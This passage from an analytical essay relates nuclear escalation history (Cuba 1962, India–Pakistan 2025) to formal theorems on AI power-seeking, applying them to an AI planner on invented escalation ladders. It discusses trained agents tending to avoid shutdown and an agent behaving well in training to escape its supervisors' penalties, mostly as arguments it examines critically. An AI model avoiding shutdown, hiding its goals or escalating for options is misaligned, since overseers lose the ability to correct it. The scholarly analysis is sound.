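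Later work has mostly gone against Kroenig. In *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, Logan (2022) re-examined the conflicting statistical studies and noted, among other problems, that stockpile totals are a poor measure of usable force. In one year, the United States had 11,232 strategic warheads but had loaded barely half of them on delivery vehicles. *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory* (McGinnis-Welsh, 2024) reports that when Logan re-ran Kroenig's models, superiority was no longer a significant factor in crisis outcomes. With only 20 crises in the data, there could still be an effect too small or too irregular to detect.

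If nuclear superiority discourages challenges before a crisis begins, it should affect who starts crises. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* tested this, and its results cast doubt on the view that competing for nuclear advantage is worthwhile. Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin studied crises in which one arsenal was much larger than the other. According to Preble and Ruiz, Fanlo and Sukin found that having more weapons either gave no advantage or made things worse, because a weaker state fighting for survival tends to show more resolve.

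In *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald argue that different crises follow different logics, and that results change with the choice of cases, models and codings partly because studies pool these crises together. The statistics can rule out a large, uniform advantage from having more warheads, but they can't show what a particular leader gained from a particular advantage.

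### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 the United States could deliver thousands of nuclear warheads by missile, submarine and bomber, and the Soviet Union had nothing comparable. Yet this superiority does not seem to have made President Kennedy feel freer to act. When his advisers discussed the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October, he asked what difference they made, since the Soviets had "enough to blow us up now anyway". After the crisis he told his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that the missiles in Cuba alone, which he put at about two dozen, would have been a substantial deterrent to him.

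Kennedy could have ordered an air strike or an invasion, but he chose a naval blockade. He also considered trading the obsolete American Jupiter missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned that allies would stop trusting American promises. Kennedy thought any rational person would consider the trade fair, and he sent his brother Robert to offer it secretly to the Soviet ambassador. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, and the United States later removed the Jupiters from Turkey.

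Preble and Ruiz conclude from these records that nuclear superiority was irrelevant at the moment of decision. The records support this conclusion about Kennedy, who did not think the larger arsenal made an attack acceptable. They are much weaker evidence about Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. Kroenig's theory covers both sides, and having the smaller arsenal could have made Khrushchev more anxious to settle even though Kennedy was no bolder for having the larger one.

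The Americans also had a large advantage in conventional forces around Cuba. Six of Kennedy's former advisers, including McNamara and Bundy, wrote in *Time* magazine in 1982 that the crisis had shown that nuclear superiority was insignificant and that conventional strength close at hand was important. They had reasons to defend their conduct, but the blockade fits their account. Kennedy could impose it because his navy controlled the surrounding sea.

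Even with that advantage, he didn't control what followed. On 27 October American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The Americans didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Accounts differ on how close he came, but the danger was of the kind Jervis had in mind, and it arose because the stronger navy used its strength on a low rung.

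Scholars still disagree about what American forces could have done at higher levels of escalation. Brendan Green and Austin Long, in *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (2019), reject Bell and Macdonald's judgement that the United States had no military incentive to use nuclear weapons first. They may be right that a first strike would have greatly reduced the damage the Soviet Union could do. If so, an officer could have listed a first strike among the options, but Kennedy would still have ruled it out.

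Kennedy's administration also hid the trade, even from Vice President Johnson. Bundy later admitted that the secrecy had misled colleagues and successors into believing that standing firm had been enough. A later president who relied on the public account, or an AI trained on old histories that repeated it, would have overestimated what superiority had achieved.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

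India and Pakistan have nuclear arsenals of similar size, but India has larger conventional forces. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist camps, some of them in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland. It called the strikes measured and non-escalatory, and said it had avoided military targets.

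Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian aircraft that night. India's chief of defence staff later acknowledged losses without giving a number. Both sides then used drones and artillery. On 10 May India hit several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan near the army's headquarters in Rawalpindi, and Pakistan attacked Indian bases in return. That same day the two countries agreed to a ceasefire, which President Trump announced.

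Both governments said they had controlled the escalation. Indian leaders argued they had struck deep inside a nuclear-armed state, reached its air bases and shown that its nuclear threats were a bluff. Pakistani leaders argued they had answered each Indian move, brought down modern aircraft and restored deterrence. The fighting is consistent with both accounts because it stopped before either side had to show what it would do next. An outside observer cannot tell whether Pakistan accepted the ceasefire because it feared India's next step, India accepted it because it feared Pakistan's, or both accepted it because they could already claim victory.

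India's forces widened the options its leaders thought they had. They had sent soldiers across the line of control in Kashmir in 2016 and aircraft to bomb a site at Balakot in 2019, and in 2025 they went further in both targets and weapons. India could now start the fighting at a higher level than before. But Pakistan had a worthwhile reply at each stage, so India did not have escalation dominance by RAND's test and could not decide alone where the fighting would end.

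Pakistan's options may have widened as well. Its success in the air on the first night gave its leaders something to show their public, so an advantage at one level of escalation may have been useful partly because it made stopping easier.

### Options on paper and outcomes within reach

Extra weapons give a government more actions to choose from, but only the outcomes it can bring about matter for power-seeking. Kennedy's larger arsenal gave him many more ways to attack the Soviet Union, but he saw no additional outcome that he was willing to use it to achieve. His navy made the blockade possible. India's aircraft and missiles could hit targets in Punjab but could not force Pakistan to surrender.

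Military advantage seems most like power when a state's leaders accept the consequences of using it and the opponent lacks a good reply. Conventional forces meet those conditions more often than nuclear ones because they can seize a disputed object or close a sea route. Nuclear superiority might still help against an opponent that has few weapons and can't protect them. Kennedy's conduct and the later statistical work give little reason to think nuclear superiority adds freedom of action against a large, protected arsenal.

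If Kroenig's original figures are right, superior states get what they want more often, and a planner would have a reason to acquire superior forces. But the figures wouldn't show that it should escalate, because they measure whether each side achieved its goals, not how far it escalated. Superior states also failed in nearly half the cases. A model that lets the stronger side choose "the opponent gives way" would therefore overstate that side's power, because the opponent makes that choice and the stronger side can at most change the odds.

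## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Kennedy's unused warheads suggest that a theory of power-seeking needs a measure of what an agent can bring about, not of how many weapons it has. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proposed such a measure in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* and used it to turn Omohundro's and Bostrom's informal arguments into theorems. The finished version appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2021.

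### Putting a number on options

Turner and his co-authors work with Markov decision processes, the model behind the village bus trip. For a state *s* and a discount factor γ, they define

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

The reward function R gives a reward R(*s*) for being in state *s*. The optimal value V\*(*s*, γ) is the largest discounted total reward that an agent starting in *s* could collect under R. E is an average over many reward functions, which represent the different goals the agent might have. Subtracting R(*s*) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect.

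A reward of 1 in every later step adds up to γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the fraction at the front, (1 − γ)/γ, turns this back into 1. POWER is therefore the reward per step that an agent could get from the next step on, averaged over the goals it might have.

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with *k* rooms and can enter any one of them and stay for good. Its goal gives each room an independent random reward, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the agent picks the room with the highest reward. On average, *k* random points divide the interval from 0 to 1 into *k* + 1 equal pieces, so the highest reward averages *k*/(*k* + 1). The corridor's POWER is therefore 1/2 with one room, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three. If the rooms are several steps away, these figures still hold approximately for a patient agent, with γ near 1, because the steps on the way count for little.

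The gains shrink quickly, from 1/6 for a second room to less than 1/100 for an eleventh. An outcome also adds less if the agent can reach it but not stay in it. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent can stay in one place for good but can visit a second place only every other step. For a patient agent, this position has a POWER of 7/12, compared with 1/2 for a dead end and 2/3 if the agent could stay in either place.

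POWER is also nearly the same in two states if the agent can always move from either to the other in one step. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 when γ is 0.99. A patient agent therefore gains almost no POWER from moving up one rung of an escalation ladder if it can always step back down.

### Why most relabellings favour the larger set

We calculated that three in four patient villagers took the bus by assuming that their favourites were divided evenly among four places. The theorems replace this assumption with a count. They start from any reward function and consider its *relabellings*, which are all the ways of distributing the same rewards among the states.

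*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the count with a simplified game of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the agent playing the game values the three endings at 10, 5 and 0, in one of the six possible orders.

| Value of death | Value of cherry | Value of apple | Best ending |
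|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Going right is best in four of the six rows, which can be shown without listing them. In any row where death is best, swapping the values of death and the cherry produces a row where the cherry is best. Different starting rows produce different results, so survival is best in at least as many rows as death. Swapping death with the apple produces a second set of rows, where the apple is best, so survival is best in at least twice as many rows as death.

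Turner and colleagues' theorem extends this from single endings to whole paths. Suppose that, after swapping some states' names, every path open after action B matches a path open after action A. Then at least as many relabellings of any reward function make A the best choice as make B the best choice. The theorem applies only when the agent can't reach the states beyond A and B by any other route. If A also opens an extra path that would be the best one for some goal, then for at least some reward functions, strictly more relabellings make A the best choice than B.

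The theorem is weaker than the phrase "any reward function" suggests. If we know that an agent wants to die, the theorem still holds for its goal, because most relabellings of that goal favour survival, but it gives us no reason to expect that agent to survive.

A state with no exit does badly in the count because it offers only one future, which is to stay there. Any other state where the agent could stay offers a relabelled copy of that future, so if there are several such states, they outnumber the one with no exit. Researchers usually model shutdown or destruction as a state with no exit. An agent can avoid destruction without fearing it, because some other state will usually serve its goal better. But if the only alternative is another state with no exit, the two tie in the count.

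A related theorem covers agents that maximize their average reward over an endless future. They tend not to end up in any given state if there are other states where they could stay. A robot like this might still cross the middle of a room on its way somewhere else. But it can't pass through a state with no exit, so under most goals it would avoid that state altogether.

Turner and colleagues also mention a robot in a room with a vase. Most goals favour not breaking the vase straight away, because the robot can break it later but can't put it back together. This is a reason to delay an irreversible act, which is weaker than a reason never to do it.

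### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that the agent always chooses optimally, knows how its environment works and knows which state it is in, which are large assumptions for a war. Someone choosing a lottery ticket has the power to win under a measure based on perfect choice, because they could in principle choose the winning ticket.

Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version of POWER that depends on what the agent knows how to do. In their example there are five final states, two on the left and three on the right, but two of those on the right can each be reached only by a single action among an astronomical number of others. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. This rises to 3/4 once it has found the three easy states, and to 5/6 with full knowledge. Knowledge also changes which direction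 gives the agent more power. An agent that knows only the easy states has more options on the left, but finding the two hidden ones gives it more on the right. Similarly, a planner with a poor model of its opponent's forces could seek options that don't exist and overlook ones that do.

As in the village, the model has only one agent, so the theorem doesn't cover an opponent who reacts. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER would disempower anyone else.

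The proofs also need symmetry between the two sets of options, which is hard to find when results depend on chance. If a blockade has an even chance of each of two results and an air strike has a 60 per cent chance of one result and a 40 per cent chance of another, swapping the names of the results can't make the two options match, so the theorem doesn't rank them.

Even where the symmetry holds, seeking POWER is not always the best choice. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The agent can end up in any of three places from the first state, but in only two of those places from the second. The second action is still better for two thirds of random goals, because the first takes longer to reach the two shared places. A planner that can already reach its preferred outcome may have no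 reason to collect more options first.

### Agents that choose imperfectly

Turner and Tadepalli removed the assumption of optimal choice. In their account, a decision procedure takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the setting can switch its choice from the first set to the second. Suppose each setting that leads to the first set has *n* rearrangements that lead to the second, with no overlap among the results. Then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first.

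Many procedures meet this condition. One that picks among the three Pac-Man endings at random meets it trivially, because it survives two times in three whatever its setting. "Seeking power" therefore describes where a procedure tends to end up and doesn't require it to have desires. A procedure that always goes left, whatever its setting, is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

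Their longer example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and treasure. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so a procedure that aims for the final screen with the highest reward will leave the room under most reward functions. DQN, an early deep-learning system for Atari games, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could send it anywhere else. With an algorithm that explores further, designers can swap the values of a key in the first room and a sword in another, and the player will go for the sword instead of the key. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable, and so to produce power-seeking under more settings.

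The result depends on whether the procedure attaches rewards to moves or to final screens. Suppose the player has five possible moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder at once. If each move gets a reward, four in five relabellings favour some other move, and the player dies. If each final screen gets a reward, most relabellings favour climbing down, because a living player can reach many more screens. A military planner that scored each act against its rules of engagement would be closer to the first case, and one that scored only how the war ended, closer to the second. Turner and Tadepalli think the first kind is less worrying but also less useful.

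### Goals that fit the training

Deployed agents don't have goals picked at random from all possible goals, so Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the goals that are consistent with training. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. The set usually has many members because training gives no information about the value of states the agent never visited.

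Their example is CoinRun, a game in which an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its training fitted a goal of reaching the coin and a goal of reaching the end equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end instead of going to the coin.

Krakovna and Kramar then consider a trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. Suppose it can reach *n* states it could keep returning to. For any goal that is compatible with the training and favours shutdown, swapping the rewards for shutdown and one of these *n* states gives a goal that favours carrying on. The new goal fits the training just as well, because the swap affects only states the agent never visited. So at least *n* in every *n* + 1 compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is 80 per cent for four such states and 99 per cent for ninety-nine.

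That figure depends on several assumptions. The agent must learn a goal, it must be patient, and no reward can be negative. In this model shutdown gives one reward and then no more, so an agent that expected only negative rewards would prefer it. The new situation must also leave the agent unable to reach any state it met in training. A war could come close to meeting this condition, because a planner trained on small crises would have no rewards from an actual nuclear exchange, although its designers could train it on simulated ones. But most steps up an escalation ladder lead to situations that share a lot with the previous one.

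The estimate of the danger as *n*/(*n* + 1) depends mainly on the assumption that training picks at random among the compatible goals. The CoinRun result suggests that it doesn't. The agent learned the wrong goal, as Krakovna and Kramar would fear, but the goal was a simple one that an observer could have guessed. If trained agents tend to carry simple goals into new situations, designers still have reason to worry about which goals those are, but the estimate no longer holds.

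### Does the count say anything about real goals?

Turner and colleagues raised the same doubt about their own theorem. The count gives every relabelling equal weight, although some are likelier than others, and designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They answered that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli added that reward shapes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations. Counting reward functions therefore doesn't necessarily count trained agents' goals.

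The philosopher David Thorstad takes this doubt furthest in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). An agent acts on its own goal, so its behaviour doesn't depend on what most relabellings of that goal would favour. The proportion of relabellings that favour an action could matter only if designers or training could easily have given the agent one of those other goals. Thorstad gives the example of someone who can help an old lady, rob her, insult her or murder her. Three quarters of the relabellings of a decent person's values favour one of the three bad acts, but we can infer almost nothing from this about the chance that a decent person will commit one. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the proportion without making the person more dangerous.

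Thorstad thinks training can make some values far more likely than others in an AI, as upbringing did for a decent person. In a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad reports asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a badly worded goal need not produce monstrous behaviour in a system that understands what people mean. The refusal is weaker evidence about motivation, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may differ from what it does partway through a long task.

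The philosopher Christian Tarsney offers the best defence of counting in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney uses random goals to represent ignorance about what an agent wants, without assuming that anyone will choose an agent's goals at random. If most goals lead to power-seeking, designers have to overcome that default, and it may be hard to be very confident before deployment that they have. On this view, Thorstad's decent person is someone whose upbringing overcame the default. How far AI training overcomes it is an empirical question, and Tarsney is unsure whether overcoming it will be hard.

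*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes an argument that relies less on the count. An agent with broad, harmful goals might behave well during training because it expects its supervisors to penalise anything else. Its good behaviour would earn high rewards, so training could strengthen the goals that led to it, even though training was supposed to remove them. The argument assumes that the agent already has such goals and understands its own situation, and the theorems establish neither.

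### How the count depends on the description

Thorstad's other main objection concerns the states themselves. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. In each state, for example, the agent might count a different number of sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. The same theorem then implies that most relabellings favour going to Dreamland.

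If real agents would go to the sheep-filled states, designers have an easy way to prevent shutdown avoidance. If they wouldn't, because they would see that these states are much alike, then the number of states was never a good guide to behaviour. The same problem affects models of war. If a modeller describes general destruction as one state, the planner will avoid it under most goals, but if the planner can choose among a thousand distinguishable ruined states, it could seek destruction under most goals.

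Turner and Tadepalli's work suggests a partial answer. In part of their analysis of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the reward depends only on how many of each of four kinds of item the player is carrying, and they reassign values among the items instead of among the screens. If goals depend on features like these, a thousand similar ruins all get the same reward and add nothing to the agent's options. This seems the right way to fix the count, but it requires a substantive assumption about which features the agent's goals depend on, and the counting argument was supposed to work without one.

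### Having options and gaining power

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow accepts random goals for the sake of argument and concludes that much less follows from them than Bostrom claimed. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires for different possible worlds are independent of one another and favour none of them in advance. In any single decision between two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, even when the choice is between launching an attack and calling one off.

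With three or more acts, there is a small bias towards those that leave less to chance. A certain result might be exactly what Sia wants or exactly what she doesn't, while the value of an act with many possible results averages out. If her desires follow a normal distribution, the spread in how much she might value an act is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its results. An act with one certain result therefore has twice the spread of an act with four equally likely results, which makes it more likely to be either the best or the worst of the available acts. Escalation usually makes the result of a conflict less certain, so this bias would often count against it. But the bias doesn't guarantee restraint, because an act that is certain to cause a catastrophe also leaves little to chance.

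When choices come in sequence, Gallow finds two more biases, one towards preserving Sia's present desires and one towards acts that allow more choices later. The second is close to Turner and colleagues' theorem, so a critic using a different method has confirmed part of it. But Gallow denies that having more choices later is the same as having power in the ordinary sense. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to deal with. For example, a state that destroys its opponent in a war can no longer make a treaty with it.

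Gallow also separates two claims that Bostrom treated as one: that something is useful to have, and that it is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one, because it would take too much effort and they would probably fail. POWER measures how useful it would be to be in a given state, but leaves out the effort and losses involved in getting there. The theorem about best choices does count rewards along the way, but only as numbers that relabelling rearranges, so it doesn't account for the fact that nearly everyone dislikes the losses a war brings.

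The theorems also don't show how strongly an agent would seek power. They rank actions by how many goals favour them, but don't measure how much an agent would sacrifice for an extra option. Thorstad points out that most people want money but don't rob banks, because they want other things too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne likewise argue that a state that seeks power will not necessarily wipe out its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

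Tarsney tries to keep what is right in the idea while making fewer assumptions. The agent in his model moves through a tree of choices and chance events, and its goal can assign any values to the final outcomes. He concludes that power is useful for most goals, but that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals.

An invented example shows how this can happen. One action gives an agent a sure choice between two outcomes. The other is a coin toss that gives it either a choice among ten outcomes or just one outcome. If the agent is hard to please, so that each outcome has only a one-in-ten chance of satisfying it, the sure choice satisfies it 19 per cent of the time and the coin toss 38 per cent. If it is easy to please, and each outcome has a nine-in-ten chance, the figures are 99 per cent for the sure choice and 95 per cent for the coin toss.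 Someone who knew only that the agent wanted options couldn't predict which action it would take. Many decisions to escalate are similar gambles, in which the agent could gain or lose options.

Tarsney's result is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since almost any goal is easier to achieve with complete control. Few steps up an escalation ladder offer anything close to complete control. The theorems would give more reason for concern about a planner that could disarm its opponent completely.

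## Which way an option-seeking planner moves on three kinds of ladder

The theorems of Turner and colleagues can compare actions only after a modeller has mapped the states and the moves between them. Kahn's list of rungs isn't such a map, because it doesn't show whether a country can climb back down or what it could get higher up that it couldn't get below. This section uses three invented ladders that answer those two questions differently, and planners with the same range of goals behave quite differently on them.

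The first two ladders have four rungs: an unresolved dispute in peacetime (rung 1), a show of force (2), a conventional war (3) and a limited nuclear war (4). Devastation, a state of general destruction with no exit, lies above rung 4. The planner can stay where it is or move one step at a time, and for now nobody resists it. Its goal gives each of the five states an independent random reward between 0 and 1, as in the corridor with *k* rooms. The planner is patient, with γ near 1.

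### A ladder with a way back down

On the reversible ladder, the planner can climb down as easily as up unless it has reached devastation. From any of the four rungs, it can reach all five states and stay in the best one. The best of five random rewards averages 5/6, so every rung has a POWER of 5/6. Once in devastation, the planner can only stay there, so that state has a POWER of 1/2.

A planner that cared only about keeping its options open would avoid devastation and have no preference among the rungs.

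Most planners would still leave rung 1, because each of the five states is best for a fifth of goals and four of the five lie above rung 1.

| Starting rung | Goals that favour moving down | Goals that favour staying | Goals that favour moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| 3 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

The 4/5 in the first row also follows from Turner and Tadepalli's count, because the states above rung 1 contain four copies of the single option of staying on rung 1.

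The table gives equally good evidence that AI planners tend to escalate (first row) and that they tend to make peace (last row). In both cases the planner goes to the state it values most, and from the bottom of a ladder nearly every other state is higher. The planners that climb gain no POWER by doing so, and climb only because the state they happen to value most is on a higher rung.

The tie between the rungs depends on the planner's patience. A planner that cares almost entirely about the next step has a POWER of 2/3 on rung 1, where it can reach two states in one step, and 3/4 on each of the other rungs, where it can reach three. This gives it a slight reason to leave rung 1, but only because that rung has one neighbour instead of two.

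Some military steps come close to being reversible. A government can stand down an alert, send reservists home or lift a blockade, as long as few people have died and the other side doesn't exploit the retreat. A limited nuclear war that both sides could step down from is much less plausible, so the reversible ladder is most realistic near the bottom.

### How many kinds of peace are there?

The modeller could replace rung 1 with ten kinds of peace, which differ in details such as who fishes around a disputed island and which trade treaty is in force. The weapons and the dispute stay the same, and the planner can move freely among the ten. The ladder now has 14 states instead of five, and ten of them are peaceful, so 71 per cent of goals favour some kind of peace and 29 per cent favour leaving it. From rung 4, 86 per cent of goals favour climbing down.

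Thorstad's Dreamland reversed the shutdown result in the same way. The modeller can also push the result towards escalation by leaving peace as one state and splitting limited nuclear war into ten varieties. Then 93 per cent of goals favour leaving rung 1, and 71 per cent favour some variety of nuclear war.

Kahn's ladder shows that this could happen by accident. Of its 44 rungs, 24 lie above the "no nuclear use" threshold. If a modeller turned each rung into a state and gave them all equal weight, 55 per cent of random goals would favour ending up beyond that threshold. *Dangerous Thresholds*, the RAND study, points out that Kahn included few rungs of purely conventional fighting, and none with chemical or biological weapons but no nuclear ones. He was writing about nuclear crises and described them in detail, so the 55 per cent would reflect his choice of subject rather than a planner's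 preferences.

Physical destruction isn't a reliable way to divide up the states either. According to *Dangerous Thresholds*, the first firebombing of Tokyo did far more damage than the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, yet leaders in both countries saw Hiroshima as the start of a new phase of the war. Sorting states by damage would miss that change. The American submarine campaign against Japanese shipping grew from almost nothing until it had wrecked Japan's economy, but no single act in it changed the terms of the war, so a modeller could reasonably treat the campaign as one state or as fifty.

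As with the thousand similar ruins, it is better to ask which differences the planner's goal depends on. If goals depend only on who owns the island, ten kinds of peace that leave it with the same owner count as one state, and only a fifth of goals favour peace. If all the differences matter independently, 71 per cent of goals favour peace. If goals treat the ten as similar but not identical, the share will usually fall between these two figures.

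There is a fair case for dividing peace into many distinct outcomes, because harvests, schools, trade and most other things people care about can vary a great deal in peacetime and hardly at all after a devastating war. But this is again an assumption about the planner's goals, not a result of the count.

### A ladder with no way down

On the one-way ladder, the planner can stay or climb but never descend. Each step now removes a state from its reach.

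| State | States within reach | POWER | POWER lost by climbing one more step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rung 1 | 5 | 5/6 | 1/30 |
| Rung 2 | 4 | 4/5 | 1/20 |
| Rung 3 | 3 | 3/4 | 1/12 |
| Rung 4 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Devastation | 1 | 1/2 | – |

The first step reduces the planner's POWER only a little because the planner still has four states to choose from, and each later step reduces it by more than the one before. A planner that sought POWER for its own sake would stay on rung 1.

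Although the measure of options favours staying on rung 1, four fifths of goals still favour climbing, as on the reversible ladder, because the planner can reach any of the five states from rung 1. A planner that knows exactly what it wants loses nothing it values by giving up the other states. The theorem about best choices doesn't resolve this conflict, because it compares actions that lead to separate futures, and a planner that stays on rung 1 can still climb later.

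The lost options matter when the goal can change. Imagine that a planner starts on rung 1 and moves to the best rung for its goal, and that its commanders then give it a new random goal. Assume, realistically, that no goal favours devastation. After the first goal, the planner is equally likely to be on any of the four rungs, so it has a 25 per cent chance of being on rung 4. Given the second goal, it moves to rung 4 with a chance of 1/4 from rung 1, 1/3 from rung 2 and 1/2 from rung 3, and if it is already on rung 4 it must stay there. Its overall chance of being on rung 4 is therefore 52 per cent after the second goal, and it rises to 72 per cent after a third. On the reversible ladder it would stay at 25 per cent however many times the goal changed.

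The conflict escalates even though none of these goals is biased towards war, because when the planner changes its mind, it can move up the ladder but not down.

Real conflicts resemble this ladder more than the reversible one. *Dangerous Thresholds* finds that escalating is usually easier than de-escalating, and objects to the ladder metaphor partly because "you cannot fall up a ladder". It suggests picturing a climber crossing a treacherous mountainside instead, with the most extreme violence at the bottom. A careless climber can slip a long way down, and climbing back up is hard.

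A step is one-way when it has an effect that the side taking it can't reverse alone. Death and destruction are the obvious cases, but precedent is another. After Germany introduced poison gas in the First World War, the Allies used it too, and neither side saw the Allied attacks as a significant further escalation. Germany could have stopped using gas, but it would have needed the Allies' agreement to return to a war without it.

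### A ladder the planner has to climb

So far the planner could reach everything from rung 1. Escalation looks more attractive if some outcomes are blocked from below.

On the blocked ladder, the planner can settle now and choose between two outcomes, such as dividing the island or leasing it. If it escalates successfully, it can choose among six outcomes, the same two plus four new ones. But escalating also carries a probability *p* of devastation. Tarsney describes a similar choice, in which an agent can accept its present position or risk a bad outcome for the chance of a more powerful position. He proves that if the new position would improve the agent's prospects for every possible goal, the agent will always run the risk when *p* is small enough. The blocked ladder doesn't meet that condition, because a third of goals rank one of the two settlements above all four new outcomes, and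 a planner with such a goal gains nothing from successful escalation.

The best of two random rewards averages 2/3 and the best of six averages 6/7. Writing *d* for the value of devastation, escalation has the higher average when

(1 − *p*) × 6/7 + *p* × *d* > 2/3.

Rearranging this gives

*p* < (6/7 − 2/3) / (6/7 − *d*) = (4/21) / (6/7 − *d*).

The numerator is the average gain from successful escalation, and the denominator is how much worse devastation is than success. If devastation is valued like any other state, *d* averages 1/2, the denominator is 5/14 and the limit on *p* is 8/15, or 53 per cent. If devastation is worth 0, the denominator is 6/7 and the limit is 2/9, or 22 per cent. If devastation is worth −5, the denominator is 41/7 and the limit is 4/123, or 3.3 per cent.

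Escalating can have the higher average reward even when most goals don't favour it. When devastation is worth 0, a planner escalates if the best of the four new outcomes, multiplied by 1 − *p*, exceeds the better of the two settlements. The chance that two random rewards both fall below *x* is *x*², and the square of the best of four rewards averages 2/3. The share of goals that favour escalating is therefore 2/3 × (1 − *p*)². This falls to one half when *p* is 13 per cent, well below the 22 per cent at which the average rewards are equal. At 22 per cent, only 40 per cent of goals favour escalating, but their gains are large enough to offset the losses under the other goals. Similar calculations give the other rows of this table.

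| Value of devastation | Risk below which escalation has the higher average | Risk below which most goals favour escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Like any other state | 53% | 44% |
| 0 | 22% | 13% |
| −5 | 3.3% | 1.9% |

Tarsney left such calculations to future research. He thought the most interesting ones would concern agents with a limited chance of success and much to lose by failing, and warned that the hard part is justifying the assumed spread of goals. The blocked ladder shows how much the result can depend on that spread. Devastation is still worth 0, but each other outcome now either satisfies the planner (worth 1) or doesn't (worth 0), as in the coin-toss example. If each has a one-in-ten chance of satisfying the planner, escalation has the higher average up to a risk of 59 per cent. If the chance is nine in ten, the limit is 1 per cent, because one of the two settlements will almost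 certainly satisfy it.

The limits also depend on how many outcomes are available by settling. With rewards again evenly spread and devastation at 0, raising that number from two of the six outcomes to three cuts the limit from 22 per cent to 12.5 per cent, and raising it to four cuts the limit to 6.7 per cent. Kennedy widened the choice of settlements in roughly this way when he secretly offered to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. A designer or diplomat may find it easier to add settlements than to estimate *p*.

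Conflicts resemble the blocked ladder when fighting is deadlocked or when one side can get only poor terms. Germany was in that position in the First World War. According to *Dangerous Thresholds*, it began unrestricted submarine warfare to win a decisive advantage without provoking a matching response. It achieved neither aim, as Britain fought on and the United States joined the war far sooner than Germany had expected.

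Germany was therefore wrong about what lay higher up, and the formula doesn't account for that kind of mistake. If escalation that avoids devastation is equally likely to open all six outcomes or leave the planner with just one, its average value is halfway between 6/7 and 1/2, or 19/28. That is barely above the 2/3 from settling, and with devastation valued at 0, the limit on *p* falls from 22 per cent to 1.8 per cent. A planner could estimate the risk of devastation very well and still escalate mistakenly because it was too hopeful about what escalation would otherwise bring.

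Governments can also try to keep *p* down while they climb. When the United States began bombing North Vietnam, it placed many restrictions on the campaign, mainly to avoid provoking China or the Soviet Union into joining the war. Such restrictions make escalation safer, and on the blocked ladder they also make it attractive to more planners.

### What number to give devastation

Treating devastation like any other state, with its reward drawn from the same range as the reward for peace, makes it the best state for one in five random goals. This result follows from how the rewards are drawn and has nothing to do with AI.

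Fixing devastation's value at 0, the bottom of the range, also changes the first two ladders. On the reversible ladder, each of the four rungs below devastation is then best for a quarter of goals, and devastation is best for none. Climbing from rung 1 is therefore better for three quarters of goals, as is descending from rung 4. On the one-way ladder, POWER from rung 1 to devastation becomes 4/5, 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 0, so the last step lowers POWER by 1/2 instead of 1/6.

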